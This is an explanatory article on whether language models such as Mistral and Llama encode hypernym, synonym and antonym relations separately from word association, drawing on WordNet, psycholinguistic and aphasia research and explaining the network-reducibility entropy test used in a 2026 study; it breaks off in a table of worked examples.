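# Do language models encode human-like taxonomic knowledge? Testing hypernyms, synonyms and antonyms against association

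## What is taxonomic knowledge, and how does it differ from association?

Taxonomic knowledge is knowledge of kinds and meanings, such as that a dog is an animal or that hot is the opposite of cold. Association is looser, since two words are associated if they come to mind together for any reason, as dog and leash do. Psychologists and linguists have long studied both in people, and researchers now study them in language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from text, where associated words often appear together, which raises the question of whether they represent category relations separately or only as another kind of association. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, reported that category relations and association are distinct in human data and overlap in two small models. How to interpret that result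 depends on what counts as a category relation and what it would mean for a model to have one.

### The neighbours of one word

Take the word *dog* and six words that lie near it: animal, beagle, hound, cat, leash and bark.

*Animal* is a hypernym of *dog*, meaning a more general word that covers it, and *beagle* is a hyponym, meaning a more specific word that *dog* covers. According to *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), the founding description of a hand-edited database of English words, x is a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". They would accept "a beagle is a kind of dog" but not "a leash is a kind of dog".

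*Hound* is a hyponym of *dog*, though people loosely use it as a synonym, a word with the same meaning. Open English WordNet, a version of the same database, defines a hound as any of several breeds of hunting dog, and HyperDic's *hound* entry lists *beagle* among its narrower terms. On a strict definition of synonymy, usually credited to Leibniz, two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true. Miller and colleagues doubt that many pairs qualify, and therefore use a weaker definition, synonymy within a context. For example, *plank* can replace *board* in talk of carpentry, but not in talk of a company's directors.

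*Cat* is a co-hyponym of *dog*, meaning that they are different kinds of the same broader thing. *Leash* is thematically related to *dog*, meaning that they play parts in the same event or scene. *Asymmetric Underlying Mechanisms of Relation-Based and Property-Based Noun–Noun Conceptual Combination*, a psychology article, uses this pair. A dog and a leash share no features but are linked by the theme of walking. *Bark* is harder to classify. It is clearly associated with *dog* because it names the sound a dog makes, but a sound is not quite a participant in a scene.

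Antonyms are words with opposite meanings. *Dog* has no obvious antonym, and the clear cases are mostly adjectives and verbs. Miller and colleagues found the relation surprisingly hard to define. The antonym of *rich* is *poor*, yet a person who is not rich need not be poor. Antonymy also holds between particular words more than between meanings. *Rise* and *fall* are antonyms, and so are *ascend* and *descend*, but most people hesitate to call *rise* and *descend* antonyms.

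Here, "taxonomic" covers hypernymy, hyponymy, synonymy and antonymy, the four relations that the 2026 network study counts as category relations. Psychologists often use the word for pairs like dog and cat, which have no direct link in a network built from those four relations and can be connected only through a more general word. Part and whole (paw, dog) is also a relation of meaning, but it is not one of the four.

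Many word pairs are both taxonomically related and associated, which causes most of the trouble in testing. Wordsmyth, a children's dictionary, lists fox and wolf as words similar to dog, but puts cat with bone among the words conventionally associated with it. This is reasonable because people often mention cats and dogs together, but both are also four-legged carnivores. So if a model links dog to cat, we can't tell which kind of relation it has encoded. The informative pairs have only one of the two relations, such as dog and leash, which are associated, or dog and badger, which are taxonomically related.

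### Properties that a test can check

Unlike association, category relations obey rules. Let H(x, y) mean "x is a hypernym of y". Hypernymy is asymmetric, meaning that H(x, y) rules out H(y, x). Bird is a hypernym of robin, so robin is not a hypernym of bird. Hypernymy is also transitive, meaning that H(x, y) and H(y, z) imply H(x, z). Since animal is a hypernym of bird, it is also a hypernym of robin, and nobody needs to learn that fact separately. Synonymy and antonymy are symmetric, so the order of the words makes no difference.

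| Relation | Swap the two words | Chain two links |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (animal, bird) | becomes hyponymy | still hypernymy |
| Hyponymy (robin, bird) | becomes hypernymy | still hyponymy |
| Co-hyponymy (cat, dog) | unchanged | not always |
| Synonymy (board, plank) | unchanged | only within one sense |
| Antonymy (day, night) | unchanged | usually back to the start |
| Association (dog, leash) | may hold both ways, at different strengths | no rule |

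The entry for synonymy is qualified because words have several senses. *Board* is a synonym of *plank* in one sense and of *committee* in another, so chaining the two would wrongly make *plank* a synonym of *committee*. Any network of words that doesn't separate their senses has this problem.

Researchers can test these rules as well as single facts. For example, in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) check whether a pair classed as hypernymy is classed as hyponymy when reversed, and whether robin and animal are classed correctly when the training examples contain only direct links such as robin and bird.

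The rules also explain why the distinction matters outside linguistics. In a hierarchy of kinds, a hyponym inherits every feature of its hypernym and adds at least one of its own. Miller and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that a friend has acquired a collie named Rex. The listener does not ask whether Rex is an animal or has hair, because collies are dogs and inherit what is generally true of dogs. (Rex is an individual collie, not a kind of collie, and a carefully built database distinguishes instances from kinds.) An association supports no such inference. Dogs are associated with leashes, but the fact that dogs have hair implies nothing about leashes.

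### Similarity and relatedness

Similarity and relatedness are broader notions that apply across these relations. Words are similar if they name the same kind of thing, as cup and mug do. They are related if they are connected in any way, as cup and coffee are. Similar words are normally also related, but many related words are not similar.

Researchers who tested early language software often confused similarity with association. In WordSim-353, for years the most popular set of human ratings, coffee and cup are rated more similar than car and train, even though a car and a train share wheels, a function and much else, while coffee and a cup share almost nothing. Software that correctly treated coffee and cup as dissimilar therefore lost marks. *SimLex-999* (2014) addressed this by having 500 paid native speakers rate pairs for similarity only, and they had no trouble distinguishing it from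 association.

*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses coffee to illustrate the difference between similarity and thematic relatedness. Coffee and beer are similar because both are drinks, but they don't play complementary roles in a common scene. Coffee and a mug do, although they are entirely different objects. Similar words can often replace each other in a sentence, while thematically related words tend to appear in the same sentence.

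The same paper shows that a purely taxonomic measure can capture similarity and miss thematic relatedness. Wu–Palmer similarity is computed from WordNet's hierarchy alone, and is high when the closest common ancestor of two words lies deep in the tree, where the categories are narrow. On 659 word pairs that people had rated on both scales, it had a rank correlation of 0.62 with rated similarity and −0.37 with rated thematic relatedness. The negative correlation may not hold for English word pairs in general, because most pairs picked at random are neither similar nor related, and a benchmark with more of those would raise the second figure.

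### Why opposites look alike

Language models learn about words mostly from how people use them in text, and an old argument holds that this is enough. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that the more two words differ in meaning, the more the contexts they appear in tend to differ. His example was *oculist* and *lawyer*, which share some contexts but not others. The idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings is now known as the distributional hypothesis. As Cao and colleagues read him, two words with nearly identical contexts should be synonyms, but Harris did not work out which patterns of context would correspond to relations such as hypernymy.

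Antonyms show what is missing. "The soup is too ___ to eat", "a ___ day in March" and "turn on the ___ tap" accept *hot* and *cold* equally well. A small calculation with invented counts makes the point. Suppose that *hot* occurs 40 times near *water*, 30 near *weather*, 25 near *drink* and 10 near *oven*, and that *cold* occurs 38, 34, 24 and 1 times near the same words. *Scorching*, a rarer word that goes mainly with weather, has counts of 2, 20, 1 and 3. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists of counts u and v:

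cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The measure equals 1 when the two lists are proportional. It is 0.98 for "hot" and "cold" and 0.64 for "hot" and "scorching", so it rates "hot" as much more similar to its opposite than to a word that means very hot.

Co-hyponyms raise the same difficulty, since most of what people write about feeding or being allergic to a dog they could also write about a cat. Shared context is good evidence that two words are alike in some respect, but poor evidence of which relation holds between them. A system that learns from text might still be able to learn the relation. Harris also allowed that where contexts differ in some regular way, the difference can define a relation. Hot goes with ovens, for example, while cold goes with freezers. A learner that tracks how contexts differ, and not only how much, might tell opposites from synonyms. Experiments are needed to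 find out whether language models do this.

### WordNet and free-association norms

Such experiments nearly always use WordNet as the standard for category relations. A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton began it in 1985. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense, and joins the sets with typed links. By 1995, it held more than 118,000 word forms and 116,000 links (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*).

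NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, the manual page for a common programming interface to the database, lists eight senses of *dog*, seven nouns and a verb. Besides the animal, they include a frankfurter, a cad and the metal support for logs in a fireplace, and each sense has its own links. The animal sense has two hypernyms, canine and domestic animal. The links from canine lead up through carnivore, placental, mammal and vertebrate to animal, and end at entity. The paths from dog and cat first meet at carnivore. Antonym links connect words, such as *good* and *bad*, rather than senses, which fits the hesitation over *rise* and *descend*. Requesting the antonym of a sense produces an error.

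WordNet has no link from dog to leash because, like a dictionary, it leaves out general knowledge, such as the fact that trees give shade. Its entries also don't always match what speakers would say. It classes dogs as placentals, but few people would say "placental" if asked what a dog is. Most people who say *cat* mean the house cat, but the editors entered *cat* only as the more general term above house cat and big cat, so that no word would be its own hyponym.

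Researchers measure association more directly, by collecting free-association norms. They show people a cue word, ask for the first word or words that come to mind, and count the replies. The share of people who answer *cat* to *dog* is the forward strength of that pair, and the share who answer *dog* to *cat* is its backward strength. *The University of South Florida Free Association, Rhyme, and Word Fragment Norms* (2004) cover 5,019 cue words and some 72,000 pairs. The later Small World of Words has about 12,000 cues and more than three million responses. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2024) collects responses to the same cues from three language models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku.

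The norms record people's replies but not the reasons for them, so they mix taxonomic responses to *dog*, such as *animal*, with other responses, such as *leash*. Miller and colleagues cite a 1965 experiment in which people replied to nouns with nouns 79% of the time, to adjectives with adjectives 65% of the time and to verbs with verbs 43% of the time. Neighbouring words in running speech rarely belong to the same part of speech, so people cannot simply be repeating words they have heard side by side. The experiment does not show that the replies are taxonomic, since *leash* is a noun too. Still, we should expect some overlap between an association network and a category network, in humans or in models.

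### What it could mean for a model to have this knowledge

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that follow in real text more probable. This basic procedure doesn't label any word as a hypernym, but predicting well after "A beagle is a kind of" requires something that at least resembles the hypernym relation.

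A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of processing stages called layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation there. Researchers can examine activations freely only if they can run the model themselves, which is why much of this work uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 2026 network study used two such models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have roughly seven and eight billion parameters and are small for 2026.

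The claim that a model has taxonomic knowledge can mean three different things. It may mean only that the model answers correctly, for example by giving *dog* as a hypernym of *beagle* and *no* when asked whether every animal is a dog. This is the easiest claim to test, but it leaves open how the model arrives at its answers.

Another claim is that the model's activations encode the relation, so that someone who looked only at the vectors for "robin" and "bird" could tell that a robin is a kind of bird. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. But the vectors can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output.

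In their 2026 network study, Abramski and colleagues make a different kind of claim, about structure. They ask whether a model's network of category relations is separable from its network of associations, or whether the two are so alike that a single network could replace both. Correct answers about categories do not settle this. A model whose free associations were all category words, so that *dog* drew *animal*, *wolf* and *beagle* but never *leash*, could name every hypernym correctly, and its two networks would still be nearly identical. Conversely, a model that consistently placed whales under fish and bats under birds could have a separate hierarchy that contained mistakes.

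## Do people keep category knowledge apart from association?

The 2026 network study compares Mistral and Llama with people, so its conclusion depends on whether people keep category knowledge apart from association. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1960s. Few doubt that people can tell a category relation from an association when asked, but psychologists disagree about whether memory stores the two separately.

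### A hierarchy in memory

In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store kinds in a hierarchy much like WordNet's. Each kind has an "is a" link to the next kind up, and each property is stored at the highest level where it generally holds. *Semantic Memory Redux*, a 2012 test of the theory by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, gives the example of Airedales. On this theory, people need not store the fact that Airedales breathe, because they can infer it from knowing that an Airedale is a dog, a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and animals breathe. Exceptions are stored lower down, so the fact that penguins can't fly, stored at *penguin*, overrides the general fact that birds fly.

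This arrangement saves storage but costs time, which makes the theory testable. In its simplest form, the time someone needs to confirm that x is a y is

T(x, y) = a + b × d(x, y)

where d is the number of links between the two, b is the time needed to cross one link, and a covers everything else, such as reading the sentence and pressing a key. "An Airedale is a dog" needs one link and "an Airedale is an animal" needs three, so the second should take longer by 2b. Collins and Quillian did find that people were slower on more distant pairs, though some later researchers failed to find this distance effect or doubted its cause.

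The equation also wrongly implies that people should confirm "a robin is a bird" and "a penguin is a bird" equally fast, since both birds are one link away. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. For *bird*, the robin ranked highest and the penguin lowest, with ravens and parrots in between. People confirm these more typical members faster than less typical ones. Rosch and Mervis traced typicality to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance, in which members of a category share overlapping features but no single feature is common to all of them.

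Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed a rival theory without the links in 1974. In this theory, a concept is a set of features, and people confirm that a robin is a bird by comparing the two sets. People confirm typical members faster because they share more features with the category, and distance in the hierarchy has no effect of its own. People could even confirm "a penguin is an animal" faster than "a penguin is a bird" if penguins have more in common with the typical animal than with the typical bird.

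People may have memorised that whales are mammals, so Murphy and colleagues taught them invented categories instead. In one experiment, the hierarchy was implicit in a set of coloured shapes (all the brown ones were large, for example). In another, people learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in a third they explicitly learned a tree of new categories. The distance effect appeared only in a fourth experiment, in which people memorised pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and use it to reason, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

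People do sometimes reason this way, as with Rex the collie. They could do the same for a "muffelet", a kind of dog that Murphy and colleagues made up, even though nobody has stored any facts about muffelets. But people don't always treat hypernymy as transitive. They may agree that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, yet deny that a car seat is furniture.

Association plays a part in judging category membership. Hampton (1997), in *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions*, separated the effects of typicality and association on how fast people confirm that something belongs to a category. Hampton measured association by how often people name the item when asked for members of the category. Making the false sentences harder to reject mainly changed the effect of typicality. Showing people the category members beforehand, when the task was easy,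 changed only the effect of association. So people seem to answer "is a robin a bird?" partly by comparing features and partly by recalling that *robin* and *bird* go together.

### Spreading activation

Collins and Loftus (1975) revised the hierarchy into a more flexible network. In their theory, thinking of a concept activates its node, and the activation spreads along the links to neighbouring nodes. When a person judges how two concepts are related, activation spreads from both until it meets, and the person then evaluates the path that connects them. Activation left over at a node makes that concept easier to retrieve. This accounts for priming, the finding that people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

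The links in such a network can have types, but activation travels along all of them, so a priming effect between *dog* and *cat* doesn't show which link carried it. *The Tug of War between Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Young Toddlers* (Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira, 2025) reviews experiments in which purely taxonomic pairs and purely thematic pairs both produce priming, and pairs related in both ways produce more. Timing helps somewhat to distinguish the two relations, because thematic priming survives a longer gap between the words. One explanation, from a computer model by David Plaut and James Booth, is that *horse* at first primes *cow* because they share features, but once all the features of *horse* are active, those that cows lack interfere. A thematic pair such as *dog* and *bone* doesn't depend on shared features, so it avoids this interference.

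### How people sort relations

People seem to group synonyms with hypernyms and set antonyms apart. In 1984 Roger Chaffin and Douglas Herrmann asked people to group 31 pairs of words, each standing for a different relation. The relations came from five families: contrast, similarity, class inclusion (which covers hypernymy), part and whole, and case relations, such as farmer and tractor or dog and bark. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024), which credits the study to "Chaffin and Clark", reports that people picked out the contrasts most easily. Similarity and class inclusion formed one cluster, and part–whole and case relations each formed their own.

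Cao and colleagues report a similar blurring in HyperLex, a set of 2,616 word pairs that people rated for how well they fit the hypernym relation. Synonyms, which should have scored low, scored close to true hypernyms when the two words were within two levels of each other in WordNet. This fits the loose use of *hound* for *dog*.

Opposites also affect reaction times. Glass, Holyoak and Kiger (1979) timed people as they rejected false sentences that paired either direct antonyms, such as *boy* and *girl*, or indirect ones, such as *boy* and *sister*. People rejected the direct antonyms faster, even though they rated them as closer in meaning. If they had judged by overall similarity, the closer pairs should have been harder to reject. A stored link marking *boy* and *girl* as opposites would explain the result.

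These results suggest that "category relations" is partly a grouping made by researchers. A network that pools hypernyms with synonyms matches how people sort, but adding antonyms includes the relation that people most readily separate from the others.

### Naming errors after a stroke

The best-known evidence that taxonomic and thematic knowledge are separate comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues (2011) analysed 779 errors that 86 stroke patients made when naming pictures. An error was taxonomic if the patient named something of the same kind, such as "pear" for an apple, or used a more general or more specific name. It was thematic if the patient named something from another category that plays a part in the same events, such as "worm" for an apple or "bone" for a dog.

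Patients made about five times as many taxonomic errors as thematic ones, and all but two made more taxonomic errors. Those with damage to the left anterior temporal lobe, towards the front of the side of the brain, made a higher proportion of taxonomic errors, while those with damage at the temporo-parietal junction, further back and higher up, made a higher proportion of thematic errors. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage in one place harms one ability more and damage in another place does the reverse. Here the double dissociation is in the brain regions but, as Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira point out, not in the behaviour itself, since almost all patients made mostly taxonomic errors.

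Mirman, Walker and Graziano (2011), in *A Tale of Two Semantic Systems*, built a small neural network to show how two systems could produce these errors. Its vocabulary was 16 words in four categories. One group of units represented each object's features, and another represented events, such as eating. Both groups fed a shared stage that led to the words. After training the network on two-word descriptions of events, they tested it on naming single objects. They then imitated brain damage by cutting connections from one group or the other.

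The results match the stroke data only in part. In the intact network, words from the same category received slightly more activation than words from the same event (0.158 against 0.139). Cutting event connections raised activation to 0.154 for same-event words and left it almost unchanged for same-category words, as the theory requires. Cutting feature connections raised both, to 0.181 for same-category words and 0.158 for same-event words, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The second half of the double dissociation that Mirman and colleagues report is therefore weak. The network also had separate feature and event units by design, so it shows that two systems could explain the errors, but not that the brain has two.

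In 2017 Mirman, Landrigan and Britt reviewed the behavioural, computational and brain evidence and argued for two systems. One handles taxonomic knowledge and has its hub in the anterior temporal lobe. The other handles thematic knowledge and has its hub at the temporo-parietal junction.

The location of those hubs has since become less certain. Riccardi, Blackett and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, studied 79 people with aphasia and found that damage to the middle and front of the left temporal lobe was associated with a greater proportion of thematic errors, the opposite of what Schwartz and colleagues had found. They still conclude that the brain represents the two kinds of knowledge differently.

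### Does dog go with cat or with leash?

Researchers also compare the two relations in healthy people. In a triad task, a person sees a target word such as *dog* and chooses which of two other words goes with it best. When one is related to the target taxonomically and the other thematically, the choice shows which relation the person prefers.

*Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* gives reasons to doubt the view, held for many years by developmental psychologists, that young children prefer thematic choices and shift to taxonomic ones as they grow up. Preschoolers readily use categories to sort objects and draw inferences, and a small change of wording can prompt them to do so. If an adult points to something, calls it a "wem" and asks for another one, children expect the new word to cover things of the same kind, not things found together. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira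 found that even toddlers respond to both relations, looking sooner at an object of the same kind as the one an adult names but longer at a thematically related one.

Adults do not reliably prefer categories either. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) had adults sort 140 to 150 familiar objects into groups, and 80 of the 81 participants sorted more thematically than taxonomically. People still made many thematic groups when the instructions asked for taxonomic ones. According to *Co-activation of Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Spoken Word Comprehension*, taxonomic relations tend to matter more for natural things, such as animals, and thematic relations for things people handle, such as tools.

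Culture and language also affect the choice. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (2004), Ji, Zhang and Nisbett reported that Chinese participants were more likely than European Americans to group words by relationship rather than category. Bilingual participants from mainland China and Taiwan chose categories more often when tested in English than in Chinese.

These findings are about preference, and someone who prefers *leash* may still know that dogs and cats are both animals. Landrigan and Mirman (2018) used a variant of the task that comes closer to testing the structure of memory. They offered people only one sensible answer at a time, so *dog* came with *wolf* and *car* on one trial and with *bone* and *car* on another. People were slower whenever the type of relation changed from one trial to the next, in either direction. This could happen because the two relations draw on different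 systems, or because people search a single store in two different ways and need time to switch.

### One system or two

This last possibility is the basis of the main opposing theory, controlled semantic cognition. In this theory, a single hub in the anterior temporal lobe holds knowledge of every type of relation, and a separate control system adjusts retrieval to suit the task. Linking *cat* to *milk* is easy, but linking *cat* to *cushion* needs more control because it requires setting aside stronger associations. Damage to the control system would therefore hurt some thematic judgements more than taxonomic ones, even without a separate thematic store.

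Some of the evidence for this account comes from semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the anterior temporal cortex. Rogers et al. (2006) report that patients do badly on any task that depends on the meanings of words and objects, including checking category membership and matching pictures by theme. If the region held only taxonomic knowledge, patients should still be able to match pictures by theme.

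*Semantic control deficits impair understanding of thematic relationships more than object identity* (2017) tested patients with semantic aphasia, who have trouble controlling the retrieval of meaning. These patients struggled more with matching by theme than with matching by identity. Doing a second task at the same time also disrupted thematic matching in healthy people, especially when the association was weak. The healthy participants had no damage to their thematic knowledge, so reduced control was enough to produce much of the pattern.

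Brain imaging gives some support to both the single-hub and two-hub theories. *Neural correlates of social and thematic semantics in autistic and non-autistic adults* (2025) found that the anterior temporal lobe was about equally active for taxonomic and thematic relations, which fits a single hub. Parts of the angular gyrus, near the temporo-parietal junction, responded more to thematic relations, while one part on the left responded more to taxonomic ones. *Dissociations in semantic cognition* (2019) compared taxonomic pairs such as mole and cat with thematic pairs such as cushion and cat, and found that brain activity depended on both the type of relation and how hard the link was to retrieve. Part of the anterior temporal lobe responded more strongly to taxonomic pairs, as the two-hub theory predicts.

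A single distributed system could in principle do without any stored hierarchy. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland (2004) built a network with no unit for *canary* or *bird*. An object activates a pattern across hidden units, and context units determine whether the output is its name or its properties. Murphy and colleagues note that this produces typicality effects directly, because a robin's pattern activates *bird* more strongly than a penguin's does. On this view, category structure lies in the similarities between patterns, and the system can respond differently to different questions without separate stores. Mirman and colleagues object that such accounts handle thematic relations less well, since a dog and a bone share almost no features. Supporters of a single hub answer that dogs and bones overlap in movement and place, which the hub takes as input along with colour and shape.

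### What "separate" means as a standard for models

Most of this research contrasts taxonomic relations with thematic ones, but the 2026 study contrasts category relations with free association, which is different from thematic relatedness. Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira illustrate the difference with two word pairs. Party and music share a theme, yet people rarely give one as a response to the other. Couch and potato are associated only because of a phrase. Abramski and colleagues found that the human networks could not be merged, which could be true whether the brain has one semantic hub or two. The stroke data don't predict how much a network of associations should overlap with a network of category links.

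People's categories also don't form a perfect hierarchy, so a model doesn't need one to be human-like. A model resembles people if it is less sure that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, or if it rejects calling a car seat furniture. The human-like answer can differ from the correct one, so test designers have to specify which one they reward.

The human findings that transfer best to models concern what people can do on request. Given a dog, people can pick the wolf when the question is about kinds and the bone when it is about events, and the wording of the question can change their choice. A model's spontaneous answers are weaker evidence of what it knows. Nearly all of the adults in the sorting study by Lawson and colleagues grouped everyday objects by theme, though presumably they all knew that a dog is an animal.

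## How does the merging test work?

Abramski and colleagues built networks of words from the answers of people and models, then ran an algorithm that decides whether any of the networks can be merged without losing structure. It kept the human networks apart but merged the models' association and category networks. The significance of this result depends on what went into the networks and how the algorithm scores them.

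### Building the networks

People, Mistral and Llama each have one network for free associations, one for definitions and one for category relations. All nine networks start from the cue words of the Small World of Words.

People in that project usually give three responses to each cue. In their earlier dataset paper, Abramski and colleagues started from a version of its data with 12,282 cues and 100 sets of responses to each. To create the LLM World of Words, they gave every cue to each model 100 times. The prompt asked for the first three words the model associated with the cue, and gave "water, beach, sun" as a sample answer for "sea". They then cleaned the human and model responses in the same way, correcting spelling, making plural nouns singular and deleting responses that repeated the cue. Some cues became identical in the process, which left 11,545.

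The association network links each cue to its responses and weights each link by the number of times the response occurred. If people respond to *dog* with *cat* 20 times and to *cat* with *dog* 25 times, the network has a single undirected link between the two words with the larger weight, 25. This discards the difference between forward and backward strength.

The researchers then applied three filters, removing words that are not in WordNet, then links with a weight of 1, and finally everything outside the largest connected part of the network. The filters removed 73% of the links from the human network, 52% from Mistral's and 29% from Llama's. Some noise remains. Mistral often answered *input* or *output*, apparently echoing the prompt, even where such answers made no sense. Both words are in WordNet, so a meaningless link such as flower–input stays in the network if Mistral gave that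 answer more than once.

The definition networks link each word to the words in its definition. If *doctor* is defined as "a person licensed to practice medicine", it gets links to *person*, *licensed*, *practice* and *medicine*. The human network uses definitions from WordNet. For the model networks, the researchers asked each model to list a word's senses and then to define each sense.

The category networks link each word, in all of its senses, to the words related to it by any of the four category relations. *Doctor*, for example, links to *physician*, *medical professional* and *neurologist*. The human version again comes from WordNet, while the models supplied relations for the senses they had listed. Two of the three "human" networks therefore come from WordNet's editors, and only the association network comes from ordinary speakers. The definition and category links have no weights,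 so the researchers applied only the WordNet and largest-part filters to these networks.

| Source | Association | Definitions | Category relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24,308 words, 317,344 links | 16,200 words, 83,971 links | 34,211 words, 94,541 links |
| Mistral | 20,339 words, 199,103 links | 16,806 words, 153,771 links | 26,451 words, 236,931 links |
| Llama | 38,987 words, 546,866 links | 18,526 words, 214,172 links | 27,676 words, 110,430 links |

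The networks have more words than the cue list because responses, definitions and relations add new ones. They also differ a lot in density. Words have about six links on average in the human category network and 18 in Mistral's.

Links in the category networks have no direction, so the link between *dog* and *animal* does not show which is the hypernym. There is also only one type of link, so *hot* is joined to *cold* in the same way as to *scorching*. Because the merging test compares only which words are linked, it cannot check whether a model treats hypernymy as asymmetric or transitive, or whether it can tell antonyms from synonyms.

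Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 study, Massimo Stella and Giulio Rossetti, had already used networks with several types of link to study how young children learn words. They published that work in 2023 with Salvatore Citraro and Michael Vitevitch. The 2026 study applies the approach to language models and adds a test of whether the separate networks are needed.

### From a network to its entropy

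The test comes from network science. De Domenico, Nicosia and colleagues (2015) developed it in *Structural reducibility of multilayer networks* for systems whose parts are connected in several ways. Proteins, for example, can interact physically or genetically. Many calculations become much slower with each additional type of link, so they wanted to know which types are redundant.

The algorithm first represents each network as a matrix called the Laplacian. Take a network of four words with four links, dog–leash, leash–collar, collar–cat and cat–dog, which form a square. Its Laplacian is:

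| | dog | leash | collar | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| leash | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| collar | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| cat | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The diagonal gives the number of links that each word has, and −1 marks a pair of linked words. If the links have weights, the diagonal gives each word's total weight and the other entries are minus the weight of the link. The algorithm then divides every entry by the sum of the diagonal, here 8. Baldan, Zambelli and colleagues (2026), in *muxvizpy*, a software library for analysing such networks, write the result as

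ρ = L / tr(L)

where L is the Laplacian and tr(L) is the sum of its diagonal.

Every matrix of this kind has a set of eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions in space. The eigenvalues of the square's Laplacian are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and dividing by 8 gives 0, ¼, ¼ and ½. After this division, the eigenvalues are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can be treated like probabilities. The von Neumann entropy, which physicists use to describe quantum systems, measures how evenly they are spread:

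h = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues and a zero eigenvalue adds nothing. For the square, h = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. A network with a single link has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, so its entropy is 0. If all six possible links between the four words are present, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The term "normalised Laplacian", which the 2026 study uses, can mean more than one thing. *Layer aggregation and reducibility of multilayer interconnected networks* (De Domenico, Nicosia and colleagues, 2014), a preprint of the method, divides each row by the word's own number of links. The eigenvalues then add up to the number of words rather than to 1, and a single link has an entropy of −2. The published version scales the whole matrix at once, as above.

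### Distance, merging and the score

The algorithm next measures how different each pair of networks is, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(x, y) = h((ρₓ + ρᵧ) / 2) − (hₓ + hᵧ) / 2

It averages the two scaled matrices, takes the entropy of the average, and subtracts the average of the two matrices' entropies. The distance between the networks is the square root of the result. It is 0 for identical networks and at most 1. For example, the distance between the square and a network with only the dog–leash link is about 0.66.

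The algorithm merges the two closest networks by adding their link matrices, so a link that appears in both gets the sum of the two weights. The network with more links, or heavier ones, therefore contributes more to the result, whereas the distance formula gives both networks equal influence however many links they have.

This matters for the 2026 study because its association links have weights from 2 to 100, while its category links are unweighted and presumably count as 1. Abramski and colleagues do not say whether they kept the weights for the merging test. If they did, a network combining both kinds of link would closely resemble the association network alone.

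After each merger, the algorithm gives the networks that remain a score:

q = 1 − (mean entropy of the remaining networks) / (entropy of all the networks merged into one)

A high q means that the remaining networks, taken together, are easy to distinguish from a single network containing everything. The algorithm keeps merging until only one network is left, then chooses the stage with the highest q. If q is highest before any merging, the networks are irreducible, meaning that none should be merged.

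De Domenico and colleagues also measure how far a system can be reduced by dividing the number of mergers at the best stage by the number possible. For the yeast *Candida*, with seven types of protein interaction, the best stage had four networks left, so the measure was 3/6, or 0.5. For the worm *C. elegans*, with six types, it was 0.

The algorithm merges the closest pair at each step because trying every grouping would take too long. Twenty networks can be grouped in more than 50 trillion ways. With three networks there are only five groupings, so each one can be scored.

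With three networks, the procedure is also very simple. At the last stage, everything is merged into one network, so q is always 0. Unless the other scores are 0 or lower, the result depends on whether q is higher with all three networks separate or with the closest pair merged. The entropy of everything merged is the same in both cases, so the algorithm merges the pair if that lowers the mean entropy and keeps it apart if that raises the mean.

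### Three examples with four words

A merger can lower the mean for reasons unrelated to how similar the two networks are. Suppose two of the networks are identical copies of the square and the third contains only the dog–leash link. Their entropies are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the mean is 1. Merging the two squares doubles every weight but leaves the entropy at 1.5, because the algorithm scales each matrix before computing its entropy. The mean of 1.5 and 0 is 0.75, so the score rises and the algorithm correctly merges the squares.

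Now suppose two of the networks contain only the dog–leash link and the third is the square. The entropies are 0, 0 and 1.5, which average 0.5. Merging the two identical networks leaves entropies of 0 and 1.5, which average 0.75. Because the mean rises, the score falls and the algorithm keeps the two identical networks separate.

The algorithm can also merge networks that share no links. For example, one network could be the square, another the two links that cross it (dog–collar and leash–cat), and a third the dog–leash link. The square contains the dog–leash link but neither of the crossing links. Yet the Jensen–Shannon distance between the square and the crossing links is the smallest of the three, at 0.56, so the algorithm merges them first. The square has an entropy of 1.5, the crossing links 1, and the merged network 1.58. The mean entropy per network falls from 0.83 to 0.79, so the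 algorithm accepts the merger.

| Networks compared | Third network | Links they share | q, all separate | q, compared pair merged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| square and square | dog–leash | all | 0.33 | 0.49 | merge |
| dog–leash and dog–leash | square | all | 0.63 | 0.45 | keep apart |
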